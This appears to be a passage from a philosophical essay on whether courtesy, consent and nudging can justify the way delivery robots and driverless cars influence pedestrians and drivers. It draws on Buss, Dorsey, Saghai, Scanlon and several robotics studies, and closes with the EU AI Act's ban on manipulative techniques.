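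To show that indirect acknowledgement isn't enough, she imagines a community in which everyone leaves everyone else free to pursue their own ends and nobody fears interference. One member could still insult another by staring into the distance or examining her fingernails whenever he tried to speak to her, implying that his feelings didn't matter.

On this view, a courtesy term in a planner acknowledges the other driver only indirectly. The car takes her loss into account, but she may never learn that it did. If the car indicates early, or leaves a visible gap before moving in, she can see that it has taken her into account. Buss includes driving through town among the occasions when we must do something in particular to avoid being rude.

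Buss also explains why politeness can't make up for harm. When someone is obviously damaging another person's serious interests, polite gestures lose their usual meaning. A delivery robot that says "excuse me" while pushing a pedestrian off the kerb is making an empty gesture. We may also have to be rude to save a life, because saving it is the more serious duty.

Dale Dorsey argues in *Doing What's Done* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that manners don't need a moral basis and that we have reason to follow customs simply because they are customs. Cheering a brilliant solo in the middle of a piece is polite at a Sonny Rollins concert and rude at a Glenn Gould recital, even though the listener admires both musicians equally and neither would doubt his own worth because of the listener's behaviour. A sensible host also wouldn't feel degraded if a foreign guest passed the dishes the wrong way. Dorsey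 concludes that respect can't explain all our reasons to be polite.

His examples work best for customs where little is at stake. When a car cuts in, the driver behind has to brake, so she has a complaint whether or not a custom exists. Here the custom mainly settles what consideration for her requires, such as whether cars take turns where two lanes merge.

Roboticists include courtesy among their design goals without taking sides in this debate. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), by Francis and colleagues, proposes eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity and responding appropriately to context. They define politeness as behaving respectfully and considerately towards people. They point out that the principles overlap, since a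 robot that can't predict where people are going can't politely keep out of their way.

The principles can also conflict. If a robot and a person meet at a narrow doorway and both stop, a proactive robot might go first to end the deadlock, while a polite one might back up. Going first is probably better if the person is waving the robot through and worse if she is carrying a heavy box, so the robot also has to judge the context.

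### Can a machine show respect, or only conform?

Buss writes that treating people with respect means acting in a way that acknowledges their dignity, and doing so because they have it. A planner lets a driver go first because that lowers its total cost. If respect requires that motive, a planner that only minimises a cost function does not respect anyone, even when it drives considerately.

A courteous car isn't a hypocrite, even though it feels no regard for anyone. A hypocrite expresses regard he lacks, often to hide contempt, and the car has no contempt to hide. Its courtesy is like that of a notice on a door reading "please use the other entrance". The notice can't feel respect, but whoever put it up chose to be polite, and visitors would be right to take offence at a ruder one.

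A robot's behaviour can express people's attitudes in the same way. If a company programs its taxis to creep towards pedestrians on a crossing because this saves eight seconds a trip, a pedestrian can reasonably conclude that the company puts little value on her comfort, and her complaint is then against the company. A robot's courtesy is therefore also worth more when its designers chose it for the sake of the people it meets than when they chose it for better publicity, although the pedestrian usually can't tell which motive they had.

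The problem hardly arises for Dorsey. If the only reason to follow a custom is that it is the custom, then a car that conforms has done everything the custom requires. A driver mostly wants a merging car to signal, take its turn and leave her enough room, so she loses little if it does this without respecting her.

Speech is less straightforward, because many polite phrases are about the speaker's attitude. Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in *Should robots be polite?*, point out that designers often base artificial social agents on models of how humans interact. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) applied one such model, face theory, which holds that people soften requests and criticisms to protect each other's public self-image. Their robot used the theory's politeness strategies when it responded to people who had broken a norm. They stress that people expect such responses to be proportionate,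 and that human strategies may not all suit a robot.

Proportion matters for the plea as well. A pedestrian standing in a delivery robot's way has usually broken no norm, so it would be disproportionate for the robot to order her to move or to hint that she has done something wrong. A sad face comes close to such a hint because it suggests that she has hurt the robot. The robot could make the same request without implying fault by saying, "Could I get past, please?"

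### Who steps aside on the pavement?

Pavements have few written rules about who gives way, so delivery robots depend heavily on custom. Chicago's City Council approved a pilot programme for them in 2022. According to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Coco began running robots there in late 2024, Serve followed in September 2025, and the two companies now have about 100 in the city. Both companies told CBS News that their robots travel at no more than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians.

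Some residents object anyway. The Asia Business Daily's *Stop Immediately* cites a BBC interview with the man leading a petition against the robots. He found them impressive until he had to avoid one while walking with his family, and he questioned why people should have to give way to robots on pavements designed for people. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes* (2026), a Serve representative responded to the petition by saying that the robots carry one three-thousandth of a car's kinetic energy and don't present the same risk.

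The reply about low kinetic energy is relevant to safety, which the petition also raises. The Independent quotes a restaurant worker who says a robot rammed into the back of her leg, and that would violate any rule against hitting people from behind. But low kinetic energy has no bearing on who should step aside. A robot could be harmless and still be wrong to make a family walk around it.

The law doesn't settle this either. Kingson (2021), in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, reports that some American laws give the robots generous access to pavements and that Pennsylvania classifies them as pedestrians. But human pedestrians have a right to use the pavement without having priority over others there, so a robot's right to use it doesn't give it priority over people.

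Chicago set a stricter standard. Its transport commissioner said the city wanted to find out whether the robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users" (City of Chicago, 2022). Taken literally, this allows no inconvenience at all, so a robot would fail if one person had to sidestep it. We ask less of people with prams or dogs. But the word "other" also implies that the robot is a sidewalk user like the rest, which the petitioner disputes.

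When customs are unclear, people tend to favour the reading that suits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Erte Xiao and Bicchieri in which an investor could send money to another player, who then decided whether to return some of it. When both began with equal amounts, returning money was a fair exchange and also made their holdings more equal, and most recipients did so. When the investor began with twice as much, returning money was still a fair exchange but made their holdings less equal, and most recipients kept the money. The encyclopedia concludes that when it is unclear which principle applies, people support the one that favours them.

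A company deciding whether its delivery robot or a pedestrian should give way can appeal to taking turns, to who arrived first, or to keeping traffic moving, and it will be tempted to pick whichever rule gets the parcel there sooner. This is a reason to let a city or a regulator set the default, for instance that the robot goes around people or waits, and asks them to move only if it can't get past.

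### Customs that are local, unfair or one-sided

Customs differ from place to place. Flashing headlights can mean "go ahead" in one country and "get out of my way" in another. Buss replies, with an example from David Hume, that opposite customs can express the same deference. A Spanish host leaves his house before his guest to show that the guest is now master of it, while hosts elsewhere leave last. A robot could therefore load local customs along with local traffic law. It will still meet visitors who misread it, and Buss advises breaking a rule of politeness when the other person is likely to mistake following it for rudeness. A robot that can't tell who is a visitor would do better to rely on signals that need little interpretation, such as slowing down early and visibly.

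A more serious difficulty is that customs can be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives discriminatory norms against women and minorities as examples, and cites experiments in which people's willingness to punish one another kept inefficient norms in place. If local drivers rarely stop for pedestrians at a crossing, a robot that learns from them will rarely stop either. Buss can condemn this custom on grounds of manners alone, because she thinks the point of manners is to acknowledge people's dignity, and that a code is a bad one if it encourages people to violate that dignity. On Dorsey's view, the custom still provides some reason to conform, and the objection has to come from morality rather than manners.

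The choice of whom to ask can also introduce unfairness. Bicchieri calls the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to someone's choice that person's reference network. Lawless objects that norms have already determined whose opinions count, and that Bicchieri's theory therefore obscures the role of power. If a company asks only commuters who walk briskly how much room a delivery robot should leave, the answer will suit them, but it will also apply to blind pedestrians and wheelchair users.

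The last objection is that courtesy depends on reciprocity. A driver lets a stranger in partly because other strangers have let her in. According to the encyclopedia, many people cooperate only if others do, as when someone keeps a shared bathroom clean as long as her flatmates do. A robot never needs a favour in this way, and it feels no gratitude. So perhaps the custom never applied to robots, and they can neither claim courtesy nor owe it.

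Robots can reciprocate in the way that matters most to other drivers, by letting them in. A company could make its whole fleet do this more reliably than human drivers do. A robot owes courtesy even if it can't feel gratitude, because the reason to be courteous to the driver behind is that she matters, and she matters just as much when the car in front is empty.

It is less clear what courtesy people owe a robot in return. People make room for a postman with a heavy trolley because he has a job to do and the load is a strain on him. An empty taxi on its way to a car park has nobody on board, so a driver who refuses to let it in is rude to no one. If the taxi has a passenger, other drivers owe her a turn at a merge, and pedestrians owe a little courtesy to a customer whose lunch is coming by delivery robot. Neither is owed more than if she had made the trip herself, and the customer is probably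 owed less, since she is sitting at home while someone else steps off the pavement for the robot.

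## Can people who merely happen to be nearby consent?

A customer who orders lunch from a delivery company agrees to its terms, but a pedestrian who steps off the pavement to make way for its robot has not agreed to anything. Consent can permit what would otherwise wrong someone, which is why a boxing match is not an assault. If the people around robots had consented to the robots' influence, they would have much less to complain about, even when a robot delayed them or broke a custom.

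Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, use the law on wrongs such as battery and trespass to explain when consent is valid. The person must have the capacity to consent, which children and drunk people lack. She needs the relevant information and must decide voluntarily. She can attach conditions and can change her mind at any time. She also has to understand what she is told. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

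In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) say that a company testing a risky robot should at least tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a real chance to opt out. They think the usual software licence agreements don't meet this standard, so even a user's consent may be doubtful.

A bystander has less chance to refuse than a passenger. A passenger can read the terms and take a bus instead. The driver in the small-gap merge sees no terms, and once the car enters her lane, she can refuse only by risking a collision. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mutual Benefit* that a company can ask its riders for consent before they get in, but can't feasibly ask everyone its cars might meet. The passenger can't consent on the other driver's behalf either, because he can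 accept risks only for himself.

Researchers who test robots in public often don't ask passers-by for consent. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes two robotic rubbish bins that hidden researchers steered around plazas in New York while people assumed that the bins moved by themselves. The researchers sought consent only from people who had actively engaged with a bin, and only afterwards. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), another report on such bins, explains that the team considered encounters with passers-by trivial. That seems fair for someone who only glances at a bin. But people who are asked afterwards can refuse only what happens next, such as the use of a video, because the encounter is already over.

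Consenting to be filmed is also different from consenting to be influenced. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025), a review of 43 papers on robots in care, education and homes, lists consent under bystanders' privacy. A pedestrian might not mind a delivery robot filming her but still object to it making her move.

### When people know how a cue works

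Suppose the delivery company put up notices explaining that its robots feel nothing and are designed to look sad so that people will step aside. A pedestrian who had read one might still feel sorry for the robot. Berzuk and colleagues worry mainly about this. People become attached to film characters they know are fictional, and even infants treat face-like shapes and certain movements as signs of a social being. If a robot's cues trigger responses this deep-rooted, disclosure may not be enough for informed consent.

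They also draw on the law. Courts generally presume that people making an agreement face to face can tell whom they are dealing with, but that presumption is less safe when a machine behaves like a living thing. Bars have a legal duty to protect customers who drink too much, because they profit from selling something that weakens people's judgement. By analogy, a company whose robots make people less wary shouldn't leave those people to protect themselves.

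Two experiments that Berzuk and colleagues cite give this argument some support. In one, researchers told participants that they could stop a tedious task whenever they liked, yet almost half obeyed when a robot pressed them to continue. Some said they obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, a reason that has little to do with social feeling. In the other, a robot got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script suited to their cultural background. As Berzuk and colleagues describe them, neither experiment compared people who knew how a cue worked with people who didn't, so the experiments don't show how much disclosure would help.

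A cue can also move someone emotionally without invalidating her consent. People buy tickets for horror films because they expect to be frightened. They consent to the fear because they know roughly what the film will do to them and could stay at home.

Berzuk and colleagues propose two design goals. The first is congruence, meaning people's impression of a robot should match what it really is and can do. They accept that no social robot can fully achieve this, so they advise designers to be open about the mismatch and, where possible, limit it to matters that have little bearing on the decision to consent. The second goal is to preserve people's autonomy, above all in deciding whether to interact with the robot.

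These goals suit a robot that someone chooses to bring into their home. Congruence is also a reason against the sad face in the plea. But the pedestrian never decides whether to interact with the robot, which is already in front of her, so the second goal helps her little. Designers would also need to know how much mismatch is too much, and Berzuk and colleagues advise them only to judge case by case.

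### Does using the road count as agreeing?

Perhaps people consent tacitly, by what they do. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that anyone who uses a country's territory, even just by travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to obey its laws. Similarly, one could say that people who drive on a motorway accept the usual risks and annoyances of traffic, which now include robot cars.

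David Hume's reply to the argument about governments applies here too. In *Of the Original Contract*, he imagines a man who was carried on board a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. It would be absurd to say that the man accepts the captain's authority by staying. Avoiding roads and pavements is less drastic than drowning, but most people can't get to work or see a doctor without using them, so we can infer little from their presence there about what they accept.

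Tacit consent would also be limited to the risks people know about. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Millar and Heppner report that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to test its own software. Even if pedestrians accept the ordinary risks of traffic, Herzberg can't have accepted this one, because she had no way of knowing about it.

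A driver's behaviour when she meets the car is better evidence of consent. If the car indicates and holds back, and the driver behind eases off to open a gap, we can infer that she is willing to let it in. If she brakes because the car is already entering her lane, we can infer only that she doesn't want a collision. In the false start, she may drop back willingly, but she is agreeing to a merge that the car isn't going to make.

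A car might also misread a driver, for example if she slows down because she is distracted and the car treats this as an invitation. Sarathy and colleagues call this apparent consent. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that another person consents may escape liability, for example if he shakes hands with a stranger without knowing that she hates being touched. But this excuses only honest mistakes, so a company couldn't rely on it if it knew that its cars often misread drivers.

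### What would people agree to if somebody asked them?

When there is no time to ask for consent, it can be enough that the person would have given it. Sarathy and colleagues call this presumed consent, and one of their examples is a bystander who breaks a child's arm while pushing him out of the way of traffic. Presumed consent would also cover the car that bluffs a driver into slowing down because a van hides a child from her, since hardly any driver would refuse if she had time to hear the reason. It doesn't cover a bluff that only saves the car's passenger a few seconds.

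In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply this test, we compare the objections that people in different positions would have to a principle and to its alternatives, rather than predict what a particular person would say. The objections must come from a person's position, not personal taste, so a driver can't reject a principle just because she dislikes robots.

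If a principle let a car cut in whenever this got its passenger there sooner, the driver behind would have a strong objection. She would have to brake for any gain, however small, and always be ready to do so. But if a car could never make anyone brake, its passenger might be stuck at the end of a slip road indefinitely. A compromise would let a car make the driver behind brake gently if it has signalled and is unlikely to find a better gap. She loses a few seconds and probably needs the same permission when she joins a motorway herself. The passenger has to wait only when waiting is a minor inconvenience. It is hard to see how either could reasonably reject this compromise.

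By this standard, the small-gap merge is wrong at the costs we first gave it. If we treat the car's costs as the passenger's, waiting would have cost him 3, and cutting in cost the driver 4. The merge might have been acceptable if the car had been about to run out of slip road. The case for cutting in is weaker still if the car is an empty taxi, because the delay affects no passenger.

People will disagree about how long a car should wait before it pushes in, and Scanlon's test doesn't give a number. Meeting the test also isn't really a form of consent. Ronald Dworkin objected to John Rawls's theory of justice on the ground that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Scanlon can accept this, because he thinks the reasons for and against a principle justify it, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. But a company can then claim only that the driver has no reasonable complaint about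 the merge, not that she consented to it.

### Can a city consent on everybody's behalf?

Communities sometimes decide for people who cannot be asked individually. Goedicke and colleagues compare tests of driverless cars with research in emergency medicine, where patients may be unconscious. American rules allow an ethics board to approve such research without individual consent, subject to safeguards such as consulting the community beforehand and publishing the results. Approval by public authorities could similarly replace individual consent to tests of driverless cars, but only if companies give those authorities the data they need to make an informed decision.

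The comparison is imperfect. Unlike an unconscious patient, a pedestrian can consent, and she would be hard to ask only because there are so many pedestrians. She also gets no immediate benefit from the test car that passes her, whereas the patient may benefit from the treatment. Goedicke and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, that the public bears the risk while companies get most of the early benefit, and they propose data sharing partly as compensation.

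Such approval can be contested, as in San Francisco, where the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, approved paid driverless rides in 2023. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments that residents sent to the commission. One wrote, "We did not consent to this," and others called themselves guinea pigs for companies that would keep the profits. But several cyclists said they felt safer near driverless cars than near human drivers, and one resident accused the critics of exaggerating.

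These comments don't show what most residents thought, since people chose whether to write. Nordhoff's tallies don't show this either. They count sentences containing at least two keywords for a theme. This method found only one sentence about safety benefits, although the paper quotes eight comments praising the cars' safety.

The resident who wrote that people hadn't consented may have been right and still had to accept the decision. Decisions by legislatures and regulators bind even people who disagree with them, as speed limits do. Legislatures and regulators give a company authorisation, which is different from each person's consent and depends on a fair and informed process. Some residents objected to the process, complaining that the companies withheld incident data and that the city had no power over them.

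A fair process also has to include the people robots affect most. One blind commenter feared that a driverless car might hit them and their guide dog. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of visually impaired people's experiences with mobile robots, recommends that people with disabilities test such robots before companies deploy them in public.

Even well-informed approval can go out of date. One of the supporters liked the cars because they weren't "pushy or aggressive", and another because they never rolled through stop signs. Once Waymo made its cars more assertive, anyone who had supported driverless cars for their patience could fairly say she hadn't supported this. A regulator could require fresh approval when a company makes such a change.

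### Why consent can't show that nobody was manipulated

Suppose the pedestrian steps aside for the sad-faced robot and says that she was happy to. Her agreement doesn't by itself show that the robot did nothing wrong, because consent obtained by manipulation is generally invalid. Before we can rely on her agreement, we have to know whether the sad face manipulated her into giving it, which is the question her agreement was supposed to settle. Berzuk and colleagues make the related point that a user hasn't consented, however well informed she is, if the decision wasn't really hers.

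Perhaps mild manipulation leaves consent intact. A customer who buys a coat after a little flattery has still agreed to buy it. But then we have to judge how serious the manipulation was, and we can't judge that from her consent either.

We can avoid the circle if the person agrees beforehand and the influence plays no part in getting their agreement. A man who forgets his medicine might set his household robot to look sad whenever he misses a dose. The sad face didn't persuade him to choose this, so his consent can be valid. The sad face may still be manipulation, but he has permitted it and can switch it off. His consent doesn't cover visitors who also see the robot look sad.

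### What consent can license

In the three driving cases, the passenger's consent covers only what happens to the passenger. The small-gap merge is acceptable to the driver behind if she opened the gap herself. Otherwise, its defenders have to appeal to a traffic rule or to a principle she couldn't reasonably reject, and neither amounts to her consent.

The false start is much harder to justify. The driver has good reason to reject any principle that allows it, because the passenger could get most of what he wants if his car indicated and waited for her to make room. A regulator might make such bluffs legal, but drivers still couldn't safely ignore them. Presumed consent covers only rare cases like that of the hidden child.

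Even a driver who wants to go faster might well refuse the slow-down's nudge into the faster lane if her exit is close, so her consent cannot be presumed. Collective approval is more promising when the aim is to sort traffic for everyone's benefit. Authorities already use traffic lights on slip roads to hold some drivers back so that the motorway flows better, and those drivers can see what is delaying them. A road authority could announce a sorting scheme for driverless cars just as openly.

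The pedestrian in the plea is the only one of the four whom the robot could ask. If it says, "Could I get past, please?" and she moves though she could comfortably have refused, she has consented. A sad face may make her more likely to move, but it gives us a reason to doubt her consent.

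## Is influence acceptable as long as the person can still choose otherwise?

When a robot politely asks a pedestrian to let it past, the request is acceptable largely because she decides whether to move. Perhaps any influence is acceptable as long as the person can still choose otherwise, which could mean that their other options remain open, that they can take those options without too much hardship, or that they can notice the influence and resist it. A robot can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

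### Open, affordable and resistible

Philosophers have examined these conditions most closely in the debate about nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word in a 2008 book. Their examples include putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, which changes what people choose without removing any option. They said a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", but admitted they had no clear definition of "easily avoided".

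In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) proposes that an influence preserves someone's freedom of choice if it leaves her at least the options she had before and she can easily refuse to go along with it. To refuse easily, she must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from acting on it, both with little effort. The influence also mustn't weaken these abilities or target someone whose circumstances have already weakened them. Time pressure, stress, tiredness and distraction all do so.

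Saghai calls an influence a behavioural prod, not a nudge, if it works on quick, shallow thinking and leaves people's options open but is hard to resist. For example, a television advertisement for a medicine might list the side effects in a monotonous voice while showing butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but not easily.

In the slow-down example, the driver can still stay in her lane or leave it. But if the car brakes from 20 metres per second to 15, she can no longer stay in the lane at 20. Whether the car has preserved her options therefore depends on how finely we describe them, and its designers will be tempted to use the coarser description. Staying is a reasonable option if it delays her by a few seconds, but not if the car slows so much that a lorry is closing on her from behind.

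It is harder to say whether she can resist, because she doesn't know what the braking is for. Saghai thinks people usually notice when an influence conflicts with a settled aim, so a driver who needs the next exit will probably stop herself from pulling out. She is less likely to stop herself if she is tired and the traffic is heavy.

Perhaps a person can resist an influence without noticing it. De Marco and Douglas describe a diner, Liliana, whom somebody is secretly nudging towards a chocolate pudding. She remembers her diet and takes the salad instead. They conclude that she easily resisted a nudge she was in no position to notice. In the same way, a driver can resist the slow-down without knowing its purpose, because she has her own reason to stay in the lane.

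The plea leaves all the pedestrian's options open, and refusing causes her only a moment's discomfort. She can also see that the robot's expression is meant to sway her. Most adults could therefore refuse easily, and the usual standard in public policy is how the average person would respond. But Saghai points out that a nudge that is mild for most people may affect vulnerable people much more strongly, and he holds those who use nudges responsible for effects they could have predicted. A child might be unable to ignore a sad robot, and an old man with a bad hip might step off the kerb because he can't bear to disappoint it.

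### Does choosing on false information count?

The false start meets the first two conditions surprisingly well. The driver's lane stays open, and she would lose nothing by keeping her speed, because the car was never going to move in, but she doesn't know this.

Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people keep their autonomy because they still make their own choices. Her argument seems to fit this case, since the false start works only if the driver decides to drop back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation. People who are falling in love flatter each other, hide their faults and time their phone calls, and few of them would want a courtship without any of this. She concludes that any duty we have not to manipulate people has little to do with the value of autonomy.

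One reply is that autonomy comes in degrees, or in several forms, and making a choice is only part of it. The driver's values and ability to reason are intact, but her false belief makes her worse at achieving her goals of keeping her speed and staying safe. Pressure can also reduce her autonomy without amounting to coercion. On courtship, the encyclopedia suggests that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would welcome may not be wrong.

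This reply works well for the false start, since hardly any driver would welcome being bluffed by a stranger's car. It works less well for the slow-down. Other drivers put pressure on her all the time by following closely or driving slowly in front of her, and we wouldn't say that each of them makes her less autonomous. Someone who thinks the slow-down makes her less autonomous must explain why pressure that a car applies on purpose is different. Both sides can still agree that being able to choose otherwise doesn't make an influence acceptable, because the driver can choose otherwise in the false start too, and it is still unacceptable.

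### Counting what a person can still bring about

Engineers have a measure of how many options a person has, which they call empowerment. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number $N$ of different situations she can reach within a fixed number of moves:

$$E = \log_2 N$$

Suppose a pedestrian can stay put or move one square forward, back, left or right, and we look two moves ahead. In an open plaza, she can reach 13 squares, so her empowerment is 3.7 bits. If a delivery robot stops directly in front of her, she can't enter its square or reach the one beyond it in time. That leaves 11 squares, or 3.5 bits. On a pavement one square wide, she could reach 5 squares without the robot and 3 with it, so her empowerment falls from 2.3 bits to 1.6. The robot removes two squares in both places, but they are a larger share of her options on the pavement.

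When chance or other agents also affect the outcome, researchers measure empowerment using the mutual information between her actions and the resulting situation, which is roughly how much knowing her actions helps predict where she will end up. Suppose she could enter either of two rooms. If she picks one at random, her action determines which room she enters, and her empowerment is one bit. If the robot tosses a coin and opens only one door, she may still end up in either room, but she can't choose which, so her empowerment is zero.

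Du, Tiomkin and colleagues used this idea to design robot helpers in *AvE* (2020). A helper usually has to infer what a person wants, and it can fail badly if its model of her is wrong. Theirs is designed to increase her empowerment instead, for example by opening doors without knowing which one she will use. They believed they were the first to use empowerment successfully to help real people. Their method couldn't outperform a helper that knew the person's goal, so it is mainly useful when the goal is hard to infer.

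As a test of acceptable influence, empowerment captures only the first of the three conditions. The plea doesn't change which squares the pedestrian can reach, and the false start doesn't change where the driver could go. The measure also counts all situations equally, so a robot that blocks a pedestrian's front door may reduce her empowerment no more than one that blocks a patch of wall.

### Helping one person at another's expense

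A robot that gives its user more options may leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated five-by-five grids. Each grid contained a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that could block the way. The user and the bystander each headed for a target, which reappeared elsewhere once they reached it.

The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind took the bystander into account. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment over the whole run than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each level of ability.

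| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The layouts were the same, so the large difference in the last row comes from the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

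Assistants also disempowered bystanders without freezing them. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the target for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander, and random behaviour is a strange standard for what a robot owes people. The percentages also don't measure how much empowerment the bystanders lost.

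Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared it with an assistant that worked only for the user, in 106 layouts where the user-only assistant disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets. So an engineer who wants a delivery robot to preserve people's options still has to decide how much a pedestrian's options matter compared with the customer's.

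### Steering people who seem undecided

A robot could also limit its influence to people who have not yet made up their minds. Pandya, Wang and colleagues built a controller that does this, described in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023). They tested it in an on-screen game in which a person and a virtual robot collect diamonds without colliding.

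For each diamond, the software estimates how well the person's movements fit those of someone heading straight for it. If the fit is poor for every diamond, it concludes that she hasn't decided. Otherwise, it takes the best-fitting diamond, $\hat{g}$, as her goal, and chooses its own goal $g_R$ to minimise

$$J_{\text{courtesy}}(g_R) = -P(\text{she keeps } \hat{g} \mid g_R)$$

so it picks whichever diamond is least likely to make her change her mind. When she seems undecided, it minimises the total distance that the two of them would travel:

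$$J_{\text{influence}}(g_R) = d(\text{robot}, g_R) + d\big(\text{person}, g_H(g_R)\big)$$

Here $g_H(g_R)$ is the diamond she would most likely choose if the robot went for $g_R$. Suppose the robot is 3 units from the left diamond and 4 from the right, while she is 3 from the left and 6 from the right. If the robot goes left and she goes right, they travel 9 units in total. If they swap, they travel 7. While she is undecided, the robot therefore goes right to steer her left, even though its own journey is then longer. If she is already heading right, it goes left and lets her carry on.

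Sun and colleagues' courtesy term protects the person from being made worse off, while Pandya and colleagues' kind of courtesy protects her intention. Their formula would allow the robot to make her take a longer route as long as she still ended up at the same diamond.

They compared their robot with two others. A "naive" robot always went for the nearest diamond, and a "reactive" one skipped any diamond it predicted the person wanted and went for the nearest of the rest. Twenty-one people, mostly with technical backgrounds, played four 45-second games with each robot.

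| | Naive | Reactive | Switches between courtesy and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected by the team | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Average hesitation (seconds) | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| "It accounted for the goal I wanted" (out of 5) | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| "I often changed my goal because of it" (out of 5) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Ranked first | 19% | 33% | 47% |

The teams did best with the robot that ignored what people wanted, probably because it was easy to predict and work around. People didn't find any of the three robots significantly easier to work with than the others, but more of them preferred the switching robot, even though it made them change their goals more often than the reactive one did. So people don't necessarily mind some steering in a game where they share the robot's aim.

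In other settings, the reason a person hesitates partly determines whether steering her is acceptable. If two people meet in a corridor and neither cares which side they pass on, each is glad if the other picks a side. Saghai's test is whether a person could easily refuse if she wanted to, so it doesn't apply to someone who has no preference. He thinks influences on such a person may fall anywhere between controlling and harmless, and he doesn't conclude that others may steer her however they like.

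Hesitation can also mean that someone cares a lot and is still thinking. Suppose a woman stops outside a clinic, unsure whether to go in, and a delivery robot takes the space beside the door so that she walks on. The robot has cut short a decision that was hers to make. Her indecision may be a reason to be more careful with her, since Saghai expects people who are anxious or under strain to be among those who find it hard to resist influence.

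The robot may also be wrong about whether she is undecided. In the game, both players know all the possible goals, so the robot can reasonably infer that someone who isn't heading for any of them hasn't chosen. On a pavement, she may be looking for her keys or going to a shop that is missing from the robot's list of goals. The switching robot would then start influencing her because its model was incomplete. And although the diamond collectors were on the same team as the robot, a pedestrian has no reason to shorten a delivery company's journeys.

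### Nudging people for their own good

Some proposed robots would influence people in order to improve them. In *Robotic Nudges* (2016), Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin discuss whether companion robots should nudge their users to be more ethical, and use John Rawls's principles of justice to illustrate what that might involve. We could imagine a household robot that looks pleased when its owner gives money to charity.

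We can't defend this nudge as good for the owner, since the charity gets the money. Saghai distinguishes nudging in general from what Thaler and Sunstein call libertarian paternalism, which covers only nudges that benefit the person by his own standards. A robot that puts a man's walking shoes by the door because he has resolved to exercise fits this description. If he hasn't, the robot's designers are relying on their own view of how he should live.

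A good aim also doesn't entitle everyone to influence people in pursuit of it. Saghai points out that even an easily resistible influence can be wrong if the influencer has no right to deal with the person in that way. A physiotherapist's robot may encourage a patient to walk further, but a delivery robot shouldn't block the shorter route so that pedestrians get more exercise.

Whether influence is acceptable also depends on how important the choice is. Saghai thinks that some decisions, such as certain choices about dying or having children, should be as free as possible from other people's control, and that even an easily resistible nudge may be too much. But he thinks public authorities with a legitimate health goal may sometimes use influences stronger than nudges on everyday choices that hardly affect the course of someone's life. A robot could therefore put the fruit in front of the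 biscuits, but it shouldn't look sad when an ill owner talks about stopping treatment.

Some of these nudges may support a person's autonomy in the long run, just as the friend who manipulated a woman into staying away from an abusive partner supported hers. But a household robot can usually give its owner the reasons instead.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

European law treats impaired choice as only one part of a test for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to DLA Piper (2025), the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that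 person or someone else.

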